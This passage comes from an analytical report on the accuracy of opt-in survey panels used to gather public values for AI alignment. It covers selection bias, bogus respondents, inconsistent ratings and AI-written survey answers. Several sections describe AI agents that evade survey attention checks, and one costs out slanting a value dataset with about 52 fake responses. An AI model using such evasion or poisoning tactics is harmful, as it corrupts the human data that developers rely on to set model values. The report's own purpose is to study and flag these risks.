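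The errors also grew over time, from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, although the surveys had not obviously changed. Bradley and colleagues offer a plausible reason. In January, eligibility rules largely decided who could get a vaccine. By May, vaccination was mostly a matter of choice, and the people who chose it may also have been more likely to answer surveys. If so, a panel that has been accurate on one question may be inaccurate on another, or on the same question a few months later.

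Surveys in other countries had similar errors. In India, the international version of the Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 participants and overestimated vaccine uptake by 37% on average, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. A survey with 2,700 participants overestimated it by 14%. For Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 surveys of adults under 60 with the vaccination rate and reports a median error of 9.8 percentage points. Small surveys are not reliably more accurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized online surveys in the United States, and two missed the CDC figure.

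*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to their study, argues that no single number can show whether a survey is fit for every purpose. The correlation in Meng's identity is supposed to measure who takes part, but researchers calculate it from the total error, which also includes error from misunderstood questions and false answers. Bradley and colleagues accept that this makes the correlation harder to interpret. The objection doesn't affect the 17-point error, but it matters when trying to fix such an error, because better recruitment would not help if the problem were the wording of the question.

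### From facts to values

Bradley and colleagues argue that once a survey is wrong about one thing, it has failed as a representative sample, and researchers who want to use it for something else must give a reason to trust it there. They are right about the burden of proof, but the survey's answers need not all be equally wrong, because the correlation in Meng's identity can differ from question to question. If people who join panels like polite chatbots as much as everyone else does, the survey can measure that preference accurately even if it is badly wrong about food stamps or vaccines.

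Some of the largest errors on factual questions probably overstate how badly opt-in samples measure values. Few people receive workers' compensation, so a small number of participants who say yes to everything can make the measured figure several times too high. They have much less effect on the figure for a principle that most people support. If 8% of a sample says yes regardless and 70% of the rest sincerely agree, the measured figure is 72%. If only 3% of the rest sincerely agree, it is 11%. The errors about benefits are therefore a better guide to errors on unusual opinions than on popular ones.

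On the other hand, interest in technology may well affect both whether people join online panels and what they want from AI, which is the kind of link that produces a large ρ. Langer, a critic of opt-in research, also lists nine studies in which opt-in samples measured political and social attitudes or behaviour less accurately than probability samples did. On abortion, which is surely a question of values, the opt-in poll differed from Pew's panel by 25 points among young adults.

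These comparisons have to use a probability survey as a substitute for the truth. This is reasonable for abortion, where four probability surveys came within five points of one another. It would be less safe for a rule such as "AI should encourage people to vote", because the probability panels themselves contain too many voters. None of the AI projects reports also putting its questions to a probability sample, so there is no such comparison for chatbot behaviour.

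### Where opt-in samples do better

Opt-in samples have a much better reputation for experiments than for estimating what percentage of the public holds a view. Social scientists routinely use them for experiments such as testing whether a change of wording alters people's answers. When other researchers have repeated such experiments on national probability samples, they have often found similar effects.

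An opt-in panel can misstate how much the public trusts a chatbot but still correctly measure what changes that trust. Suppose a researcher randomly gives half the participants a chatbot reply with sources and the other half the same reply without them. In the population, 60% would trust the first version and 50% the second. If the panel is five points too trusting, the results will be 65% and 55%, which are both too high but still ten points apart. The measured difference will be wrong if sources affect people who join panels differently from everyone else. Careless answers also shrink it. If a tenth of participants answer at random, a true difference of ten points will be measured as nine.

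Relationships between variables are less reliable, because random assignment doesn't protect them. Sometimes they are still correct in a bad sample. All three American vaccine surveys correctly found that graduates were more likely to be vaccinated, even though two of them were far off on the overall vaccination rate. But several British opt-in surveys found young adults more religious than older people, whereas random samples consistently find that older people are more likely to identify as Christian. Langer lists six studies in which relationships sometimes differed between the two kinds of sample. The same caution applies to the links in PRISM between education and what people ask of an AI model.

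Little of this reassurance applies to value specifications, which mostly depend on percentages. Anthropic's project used the share of participants who agreed with each statement. A finding that "60% prefer reply A to reply B" is also a percentage of a population, although comparing chatbot replies may look more like an experiment. If people who like A are more likely to join the panel, the figure will be too high, and nothing cancels the error.

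### A realistic range

A national percentage from a weighted opt-in sample is likely to be off by an average of 3 to 6 points in either direction. The 6-point figure is Mercer and Lau's average for all adults, which includes the effect of bogus respondents. The 3-point figure comes from their participants over 65, among whom bogus respondents were rare, so it is closer to the effect of selection bias alone. It may be too low for younger people, whose reasons for joining a panel could be different.

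Errors on individual questions can be much larger. They have reached 12 to 17 points on employment, food stamps, vaccination and, in an unweighted sample, voting for Trump. Developers should allow for errors this large on any rule that divides people by politics or trust in institutions.

Selection bias adds to random sampling error, which has a margin of about eight points for a typical statement in Anthropic's survey. If the biases on different statements follow a bell curve and average 3 to 6 points in size, the combined margin of error is 11 to 17 points. With a 17-point margin, if the survey measured 60%, the true figure for the public could be anywhere from 43% to 77%.

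For a subgroup, an average error of 6 to 11 points is more realistic. In Mercer and Lau's study, most groups were near the lower end of that range, young and Hispanic adults were near the upper end, and people over 65 had an average error below 6 points. On a single question the error can reach 25 points, as it did for young adults on abortion and for Hispanic adults on food stamps. Small subgroups also add sampling error. If a fifth of Anthropic's participants were under 30, only about 28 people in that age group voted on a typical statement, which gives a margin of error of 18 points before any bias.

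## How many answers are careless, insincere or empty?

Some of the error in opt-in samples comes from answers that don't reflect the participants' views. In Pew's tests, between 4% and 18% of participants on opt-in panels gave answers that a sincere person would be very unlikely to give. The range is wide partly because some tests are stricter than others. In comparable tests on panels that recruit by post, the figure is 1% or 2%.

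Low-effort responses, bogus respondents and non-attitudes distort results in different ways. Bored people tend to pick whichever option comes first, people who want the payment tend to say yes, and people without an opinion may give one answer today and another next week.

### Low-effort responses

Low-effort answers mostly have ordinary causes. According to the research reviewed in *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding*, workers on crowdsourcing platforms, who do small online tasks for pay, often try to earn the money with less time and effort. Attention also falls as a survey gets longer, and people who never meet the researchers may feel less responsible for answering well.

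To identify careless participants, researchers look for people who give the same answer to every question, contradict themselves or fail an attention check. The rates they find vary widely, and a review cited in *Understanding professional development challenges of Chinese public health professionals* found a range of 20% to 50%. Figures this high probably count everyone who was careless at some point, whereas the contamination rate is a share of answers. If a third of participants were careless on a quarter of the questions, about 8% of the answers would be careless.

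In a more typical example, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics to judge which patient should receive a donated kidney. About 13% failed at least one attention check.

Varying the order of the answers provides another measure, without requiring anyone to decide which participants are careless. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) surveyed 11,114 American adults from an opt-in marketplace in November 2024 and randomly varied the order of the answers on 13 questions. One question asked whether undocumented immigrants should be able to stay in the country legally. 43% chose "no" when it came first, and 34% chose it when it came second.

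If a share q of participants always picks the first option and a share t of the others sincerely says no, the two results are:

"no" first: q + (1 − q) × t

"no" second: (1 − q) × t

The difference is q, so the nine-point gap is what we would see if 9% of participants always picked the first answer. The average gap across all 13 questions was seven points. It was three points for people aged 65 and over, 11 for those under 30 and 12 for Hispanic participants. This method misses people who click at random, because their choices don't depend on the order. It may also count sincere people whose opinions are so weak that the order sways them.

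### Pew's study of bogus respondents

The most detailed evidence on bogus respondents comes from *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020), a Pew study with more than 60,000 interviews. In March and April 2019, Pew asked the same questions of at least 10,000 people from each of six online sources: three commercial opt-in panels or marketplaces, one crowdsourcing platform, and two panels that recruit from randomly selected home addresses. The questionnaire resembled an ordinary political poll, but six questions asked for answers in the participant's own words. Researchers read and classified all 375,834 written answers.

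They counted a participant as bogus for doing any of four things:

- taking the survey more than once
- reporting that they lived outside the United States
- giving two or more written answers that had nothing to do with the question
- giving a favourable answer to all seven questions about political leaders and a health care law

By this definition, 7% of the crowdsourced participants were bogus, compared with 4% to 6% of those on the opt-in panels and 1% on the address-recruited panels. These figures are probably underestimates, since a liar who took the survey once, claimed to live in Ohio and varied their answers would pass all four tests.

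Many of the irrelevant written answers read like product reviews ("Great product"), presumably because people who take surveys for money mostly take market research surveys. When asked what they wanted elected leaders in Washington to get done, 117 people pasted in text from biographies of George Washington. Moderators of a project that collects written principles can easily spot answers like these, but an "agree" vote from the same person looks the same as a sincere one.

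Bogus respondents tended to choose positive answers rather than answer at random. Among them, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of the health care law known as Obamacare, an unusual combination. This is partly because approving of everything was one of the four tests used to identify them. Kennedy and colleagues therefore set aside the people who had approved of everything. Among the remaining bogus respondents who took the survey more than once, 80% still approved of the health care law and 42% had a favourable view of Vladimir Putin. In more reliable polls, the figures for the public were about 50% and 9%. A follow-up experiment that shuffled the order of the answers confirmed that people who approved of everything were seeking out the positive option, not just picking the first one.

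Removing the bogus respondents lowered the share of people who said the country was heading in the right direction.

| Source | With bogus respondents | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing platform | 37% | 33% |
| Opt-in panel 1 | 39% | 37% |
| Opt-in panel 2 | 37% | 35% |
| Opt-in panel 3 | 38% | 36% |
| Address-recruited panel 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Address-recruited panel 2 | 31% | 31% |

Removing respondents who failed the tests hardly changed the answers to questions without an obviously positive answer, such as which party people supported. Even on this question, removal closed only about a quarter to a third of the gap between opt-in and address-recruited panels. The rest must come from selection bias or bogus respondents who passed the tests.

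### Is the problem growing?

In his 2024 survey, Mercer asked about four things that almost nobody could truthfully claim. About 6% of participants said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented. Participants also said they had received payments in 2023 from a government agency that closed in 1920 (9%), served on a rare type of icebreaker (8%) and visited the International Space Station (10%). Overall, 18% said yes to at least one of the four.

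That is about three times the rate on the opt-in panels in 2019, but the tests and suppliers differed. A measure Pew used more than once shows no sign of an increase. In its 2021 benchmarking survey, 8% of opt-in participants said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon experiences. In 2024, 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15.

| Test | Address-recruited or other probability panels | Opt-in panels | Crowdsourcing platform |
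|---|---|---|---|
| Bogus by any of four tests, 2019 | 1% | 4–6% | 7% |
| Favourable answer to all seven questions, 2019 | Under 0.5% | 1–3% | 4% |
| Yes to at least 10 yes/no questions, 2021 and 2024 | 1–2% | 7–8% | Not tested |
| Yes to at least one near-impossible claim, 2024 | Not tested | 18% | Not tested |

Some of the 18% may have misread a question or clicked the wrong button, but most probably didn't just make an honest mistake, because removing them cut the share who said yes to at least ten other questions from 7% to 1%. Meta removed roughly one participant in eleven from Community Alignment, which falls within the same range. The AI projects that checked their participants should have lower rates than Pew found, since Pew measured what a supplier delivers before anyone cleans the data.

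Bogus respondents also seem to favor election winners. In the 2024 survey, people who said yes to ten or more questions claimed to have voted for Trump over Kamala Harris by 30 points. In the 2021 survey, people who did the same claimed to prefer Joe Biden, the winner in 2020, by 34 to 51 points.

Because of this preference, removing bad answers made the 2024 estimate less accurate. Before any removals, Trump and Harris were tied at 48%, close to Trump's actual win of about two points. After Mercer removed everyone who had claimed something near-impossible, Harris led by three points. The remaining participants leaned towards Harris, and the bogus Trump voters had offset this.

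### How bad answers change a percentage

A simple formula gives the size of the distortion. If e is the contamination rate, then:

observed share = (1 − e) × true share + e × share among bad answers

Here the "true share" is the share among sincere participants, so the formula leaves out selection bias. Suppose that 5% of people truly support a rule, 5% of the answers are bad, and 70% of the bad answers agree with it:

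observed share = 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 70% = 4.75% + 3.5% = 8.25%

The survey overstates support by nearly two-thirds, and 42% of the apparent supporters (3.5 out of 8.25) are insincere. The 70% figure is realistic, since the 2019 results imply that roughly 70% to 90% of the people Pew removed had said the country was heading in the right direction, although rounding in the published figures makes this estimate imprecise.

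Rearranging the formula gives the error directly:

error = e × (share among bad answers − true share)

The error is therefore largest when most sincere answers to a statement are "disagree" and most bad answers are "agree". It disappears if the share of "agree" answers is the same in both groups.

| True support | Observed, 5% bad answers | Observed, 18% bad answers | Bad answers among apparent supporters, at 5% contamination |
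|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.25% | 16.7% | 42% |
| 20% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 16% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 7% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 5% |
| 95% | 93.75% | 90.5% | 4% |

A developer can largely ignore a 5% rate of careless, insincere or empty answers when asking only whether most people favour polite chatbots, but not when asking how many would welcome a chatbot that flatters them, or one that helps them stalk a former partner.

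Bad answers are also spread unevenly, which is a further problem for small subgroups. In the 2019 study, 30% of bogus respondents said they were Hispanic, compared with 10% of all participants. About 4% of all participants were bogus, so bogus respondents made up about 12% of those who said they were Hispanic and about 3% of everyone else. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the question's yes/no format was partly responsible, since people answering at random would say yes about half the time.

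Bogus answers distort results more when the group being studied is smaller. Suppose a survey asks 2,000 people, 100 of them bogus respondents, whether they belong to a group that makes up 1% of the public. About 19 of the 1,900 sincere participants will say yes. If 70 of the bogus respondents also say yes, they will make up 79% of the apparent group. The survey's results for that group will then mostly reflect the wishes of people who don't belong to it.

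In a poll that Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) attributes to *The Economist* and YouGov, 20% of young Americans appeared to call the Holocaust a myth. By the same arithmetic, assuming the true figure was Pew's 3%, bogus respondents would have to make up 17.5% of the young sample to produce that result if all of them agreed, or 25% if 70% did. Those rates are high but not implausible. Mercer's near-impossible claims caught 18% of participants of all ages, and self-described young adults especially often.

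How much agreement bias affects an AI project depends on what the project asks people to do. Anthropic's participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, so someone who always agreed would have endorsed contradictory principles. The same bias can affect answers on CoVal's rating scale. A choice between chatbot replies has no "yes" option, so a careless participant may choose based on the replies' position instead. If the software shuffles the replies, those choices have the same effect as clicking at random.

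### Non-attitudes

A sincere, attentive person can also give an answer that means very little. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the data used in preference training may not record preferences at all. They trace the idea of non-attitudes to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers on several political issues were only weakly related to their later answers to the same questions. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

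Researchers can detect non-attitudes by repeating a question or by making it easy not to answer. In Pew's 2019 study, 13% to 19% of people on the address-recruited panels left at least two of the six written questions blank or gave a reply such as "don't know". On the opt-in sources, only 1% to 2% did. This is partly because Pew told the address-recruited participants that they could skip questions but required the opt-in participants to answer. When a follow-up survey let people on opt-in panels skip questions, the figure rose to 5%.

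So requiring an answer gets a response from some people who would otherwise have left a blank. It can't explain the whole gap, since people on opt-in panels still skipped much less often when they had the choice. They may be used to surveys that require an answer, or worry that they won't be paid if they leave a blank. A blank also doesn't prove that someone has no opinion, because some people have one but don't want to type it out. These figures are therefore only a rough guide to how many people have no opinion.

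Anthropic's participants could vote "pass" on Polis instead of inventing an opinion. PRISM's participants had less reason to abstain. They scored the replies in their own conversations, including replies to greetings and thanks, which few people have strong feelings about.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues tried to find out how stable people's ratings are in two AI datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms*. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people from Prolific rate the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

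Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this test, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55%, based on nearly 44,000 pairs. Those pairs probably include different models' replies to the same message, which people have good reason to score differently. The 20% figure is the better guide, though it still depends on how the researchers distinguished real inconsistency from ordinary variation.

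The researchers then looked closely at 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. One participant scored a chatbot's friendly response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, mostly because they could see no plausible basis for a preference. They classed another 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form from whatever seems important at the time. In one of these, a participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The reply could come across as either balanced or evasive.

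The 57% is a share of inconsistent cases, not of all ratings, so it doesn't mean that most of PRISM is empty. The researchers also used their own judgment to classify the cases. Even the greeting's scores have a possible explanation, because PRISM's participants often scored several models' replies side by side. A greeting that deserves 100 next to three poor replies might deserve 50 next to a better one.

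PluriHarms includes three pairs of differently worded requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version. But the average ratings of those two versions also differed by 15 points, so perhaps many participants saw a real difference that the researchers missed. For two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of participants gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

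### Removing the inconsistent raters

In the best-known result from this work, Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving inconsistent people out of PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by about 13 points.

For this test, they measured inconsistency by theme. Language models sorted the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

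inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings

Variance measures how widely the ratings spread. A ratio well below 1 means the person gave similar ratings to requests on the same theme, and a ratio near 1 means their ratings within the theme were as scattered as a random selection.

The appendix points to smaller effects than the headline figures do. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of participants and the less consistent half. The average for everyone lies midway between the two, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by only about 6.6 points.

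The 18.6% also appears to combine two results. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people and recorded the majority verdict. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels from the inconsistent half on 11. Together these are 28 of the 150 requests, or just under 19%. If the simulation used all 150 requests, removing the inconsistent people changed the verdict on 17 of them, or 11%.

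Chance may account for some of the 17. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline requests, and 64% came from the middle three of their 11 levels of harm. If 55% of people consider a request harmful, a random panel of five will reach the opposite verdict about 41% of the time. Repeating the draws averages out some of this luck, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report what happens when they remove a random half of the participants instead.

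More fundamentally, the ratio can penalise people for making careful distinctions. Li and colleagues wrote requests at graded levels of harm, so one theme can contain both an innocent question and a dangerous one. A participant might rate five requests about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, exactly in line with their intended levels. If this person's other ratings are spread just as widely, the ratio will be about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A participant who rates all five between 85 and 95, but whose ratings vary more across the rest of the survey, will have a ratio close to zero and look highly consistent.

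This may help explain why the consistent participants were also stricter. Someone who considers every request about self-harm dangerous will rate them all high, while someone who judges each request separately will rate some low. Removing the second person makes the verdicts stricter, even though that person's answers were sincere. The change would also be hard to notice from the sample's demographics, since age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted the ratio.

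Inconsistency can also reflect real ambivalence. Keswani and colleagues tested this more directly by repeating identical questions. They analysed 404 people who had passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session included six kidney decisions that appeared twice, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. Participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the decision, compared with about 34% to 38% for someone tossing a coin.

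People changed their answers more often when the choice was hard and when they weighed more features of the patients. They also changed them somewhat more often when they took longer to decide, the opposite of what rushing would predict. Keswani and colleagues can't rule out fatigue or wandering attention for some participants, and they note that one can't tell from choices alone why someone's answer changed. But a developer who deletes everyone with unstable answers will lose some of the people who thought hardest about the difficult cases, and will make the public look more certain than it is.

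## How many answers now come from machines?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, survey participants have been able to have a language model answer questions for them. On Prolific, the panel that supplied PRISM's participants, measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that roughly 3% to 9% of people do this in surveys that ask for written answers. On Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online tasks, the figure may be 40% or more. Programs that take whole surveys appear to be much rarer.

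A participant may paste a model's text into a written answer, or ask the model which option to choose and then select it. Sometimes an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser, completes the entire survey and no person reads the questions. Pasted text mainly affects projects that collect written proposals, such as CoVal, whose participants wrote criteria. It affects votes and rankings only if participants also let the model choose for them.

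A count of pasted answers probably includes some sincere opinions. Someone who holds a view and asks ChatGPT to tidy the grammar is still expressing that view, unlike someone who asks ChatGPT what to say, but the two answers can look identical.

### What participants and researchers report

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked about 800 Prolific users whether they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said yes. The share of answers involving AI is smaller, because people who have used it don't use it for every answer. Zulkey (2024) reports in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that about a quarter of participants used AI sometimes and fewer than 10% used it very frequently. If the occasional users relied on it for one written answer in five and the frequent users (say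 9%) for four in five, AI would have contributed to about 12% of written answers (0.25 × 20% + 0.09 × 80%).

Participants most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many said they used it when instructions were unclear. Proposing rules for a chatbot confused people in Anthropic's pilots, so that task may lead to more AI use than an ordinary survey does. Men, Black participants, Republicans, graduates and newcomers to Prolific were more likely to report using AI. If that pattern holds, AI-written answers will replace some groups' opinions more often than others'.

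People seem more willing to admit that they use AI to answer surveys in general than that they used it in a particular one. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked 150 Prolific participants whether they had used AI in the survey they had just finished, and promised that the answer wouldn't affect their pay. All 150 said no, although the survey software had recorded five of them apparently using it.

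*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, June 2026) reports a survey of 155 researchers, mostly from language technology and related fields. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 reported seeing AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% did, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed them. The survey doesn't show what share of the answers came from AI, because researchers can report only what they notice.

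The signs researchers rely on are also doubtful. Nearly two-thirds of the 44 researchers had treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. But Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users typically took about ten minutes to complete their survey, while other participants took about six, although chance could explain that gap. Six of the 44 had kept suspected AI answers in their data without any special treatment.

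### What direct tests find

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% of participants in three Prolific studies from May to July 2025 submitted text they did not appear to have written themselves, despite measures to deter this. Researchers used software that recorded how text was entered to flag people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answers, and checked each flagged case by hand.

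Xu and Malkin used a similar method that summer in a survey about drones and privacy. They flagged four of 50 people in their basic Prolific survey and 41 of 49 on MTurk. The Prolific estimate is imprecise because they flagged only four people, and its margin of error runs from about 2% to 19%.

Looser tests produce higher figures. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) report that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with a written question. People also copy text for other reasons, such as looking up a word, so this is an upper limit on AI use.

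Two larger comparisons appeared in 2026. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave a survey containing AI detection tests to 893 respondents on seven platforms. They also gave it to 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail the tests. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and looked mainly for automated programs.

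| Date | Platform | What the test counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Prolific | Text apparently not the participant's own | About 9% | *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research* |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Repeated pasting, or admitted AI use | 8% | Xu and Malkin |
| July–August 2025 | MTurk | Repeated pasting, or admitted AI use | 84% | Xu and Malkin |
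| 2026 | MTurk | Automated programs | 11–16% | Gordon and colleagues |
| 2026 | Nine other platforms | Automated programs | 1% or less | Gordon and colleagues |
| October 2026 (published) | Prolific | Failing any of five AI tests | 6% | Zhang, Walatka and colleagues |
| October 2026 (published) | Five other platforms | Failing any of five AI tests | 9–20% | Zhang, Walatka and colleagues |
| October 2026 (published) | MTurk | Failing any of five AI tests | 41% | Zhang, Walatka and colleagues |

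In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, so some failures online must be false alarms. If the tests catch every AI-generated response, and online participants trip them by accident as often as the in-person group did, then:

AI share = (failure rate − 2.4%) / (1 − 2.4%)

This gives about 4% for Prolific, 18% for Qualtrics (the highest of the five other platforms) and 40% for MTurk. The second assumption is doubtful because research assistants supervised the in-person group, while people at home could fail because they looked up answers or pasted text from elsewhere.

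The two comparisons conflict less than they seem to. Gordon and colleagues' main check looks for an automated browser, so a person pasting from ChatGPT would pass it. The tests in the other study would flag at least some of these people. If both sets of results are right, most of the failures outside MTurk come from people breaking the rules, with or without AI, and few come from agents. Even on MTurk, the programs that Gordon's team detected gave poor, inconsistent answers, more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Real AI agents that the team ran through the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure of quality.

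Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool, and two of the study's authors work there. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool correctly classified all 249 test surveys, half of them completed by AI, but that outside researchers cannot examine it. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, who may be more reliable than a typical sample. But Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, whose study lists only university authors, also found the lowest failure rate on Prolific, and it was not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, therefore overstate the same results when they say these show "significant penetration of AI bots in all major online survey platforms."

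Companies that sell data checks publish much higher numbers, but these cover every kind of fraud. CloudResearch flagged between 18% and 32% of respondents on three platforms as problematic or fraudulent. Research Defender estimates that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent. Neither figure separates out the responses that involved AI. Both companies also benefit if researchers worry about fraud, while Prolific benefits if they don't.

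### What an AI agent could do

Alarm about agents grew after Westwood (2025) tested an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, as described in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, also examined seven national polls from before the 2024 US election, which averaged about 1,600 participants. He estimated that adding between 10 and 52 slanted respondents would have changed which candidate led in these polls, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*.

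The numbers are small because the polls were close. A two-point lead among 1,600 people is only 32 people, so 33 extra respondents who all back the other candidate will overturn it. Reversing a lopsided result takes far more respondents. If 800 of 1,000 participants agree with a statement, it would take more than 600 added opponents to produce a majority against it.

Westwood's experiment shows that AI survey fraud is possible but doesn't measure how common it is. He writes that such fraud is occurring, but that nobody has measured its scale precisely. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying undetected in a panel, where the company tracks each account's history, devices and behaviour over many surveys. They add that Westwood withheld his code, so others can't reproduce the result. The journal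 that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One author of the reply works for Prolific and another has advised the company.

Panel companies make the same case. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" on the platforms researchers use, but accepts that the capability is real and will improve. Verasight argues in *Solving the Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that its identity checks make an undetected agent extremely unlikely. These arguments are strongest for companies that enrol and monitor their own members. Outsiders cannot tell how well the arguments apply to OpenAI's and Meta's unnamed suppliers.

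Researchers have also raised false alarms. In 2022, two psychologists concluded that humans had written less than 3% of the responses in their sample. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that later papers disputed this and traced most poor answers to people. In 2026, one group suggested that odd response times pointed to bots on Prolific. In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) challenged this evidence. The group conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its markers did not establish that bots were present, but it stood by its warning.

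Cost currently protects surveys from some agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues caught every fully autonomous agent they tested, except one whose designer knew all the tests in advance and could practise against them. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, and participants earned $1, so nobody could profit. But someone who wanted to change an AI model's values would not need to profit, and 52 slanted responses at that price would cost about $324.

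### When the supplier invents the data

In the best-documented recent fraud, the fake participants were people recruited by the survey companies. In April 2025, US prosecutors unsealed charges against eight people over data sold by two American market research companies, Op4G and Slice. According to *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, senior staff decided in 2014 to increase revenue by fabricating responses, and paid people they called "ants" to take surveys repeatedly while posing as genuine participants. The same office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (2026) reports three guilty pleas, and WZID's *Rye man pleads guilty in multi-million dollar fraud scheme* reports a fourth.

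According to one executive's *Plea Agreement* (2025), filed in the U.S. District Court, District of New Hampshire, the companies billed clients more than $10 million for tainted work, and fabricated data helped generate about 90% of their revenue over the last six years. They sometimes mixed fabricated data with real answers, which they called "scrambling the eggs". In a 2020 email, the executive briefed colleagues on a survey that needed 10,000 responses from adults with psoriasis or a related arthritis. None of its questions called for a written answer, so the clients would have had no text to check.

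WZID reports at least 64 victims, including Google and several universities. According to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers*, one researcher threw away all the Op4G data their team had bought for a federally funded mindfulness project, without knowing whether any of it was fake.

Nothing connects either company to the AI projects. But the case shows that checks on individual participants work less well if the supplier is coaching people to pass them. Language models could also make this kind of fraud cheaper. Westwood's automated respondent cost about five cents per survey, according to 404 Media, while a human participant typically earns $1.50.

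### How AI answers differ from human ones

Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared AI-generated text with answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT, so people had certainly written the human answers. The AI text was more uniform and more positive, particularly about social groups. The human answers were more concrete and emotional, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A developer may welcome less dehumanising language, but the AI text would also make the public look more agreeable and less divided than it is.

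Xu and Malkin found similar uniformity in real survey data. When they asked how drone operators should handle personal data, suspected AI answers had a median length of 31 words and covered four themes, while the others had 12 words and one theme. Each suspected AI answer therefore looked more thoughtful than a typical human one, but together they were more alike in meaning. Their average similarity was 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.35 for the rest. Only 11% of them mentioned deleting personal data, which 30% of the other participants wanted operators to do.

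Suspected AI users also answered six of nine multiple-choice questions differently than other participants did. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict data rules. AI may not be the cause. Of the 46 suspected users, 41 came from MTurk, while 145 of the 153 other participants came from Prolific, so the comparison is largely between two platforms. Xu and Malkin also suspect that some people used AI for the written questions and clicked through the rest at random.

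Zhang, Walatka and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing MTurk with the in-person group before and after removing flagged responses. They asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Removing the flagged responses lowered the average MTurk rating from 2.33 to 1.22, much closer to the in-person average of about 0.85. This question is an extreme case, since people who use AI on surveys presumably approve of it. Some of the flagged ratings may have been sincere.

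### When a model's values return as public opinion

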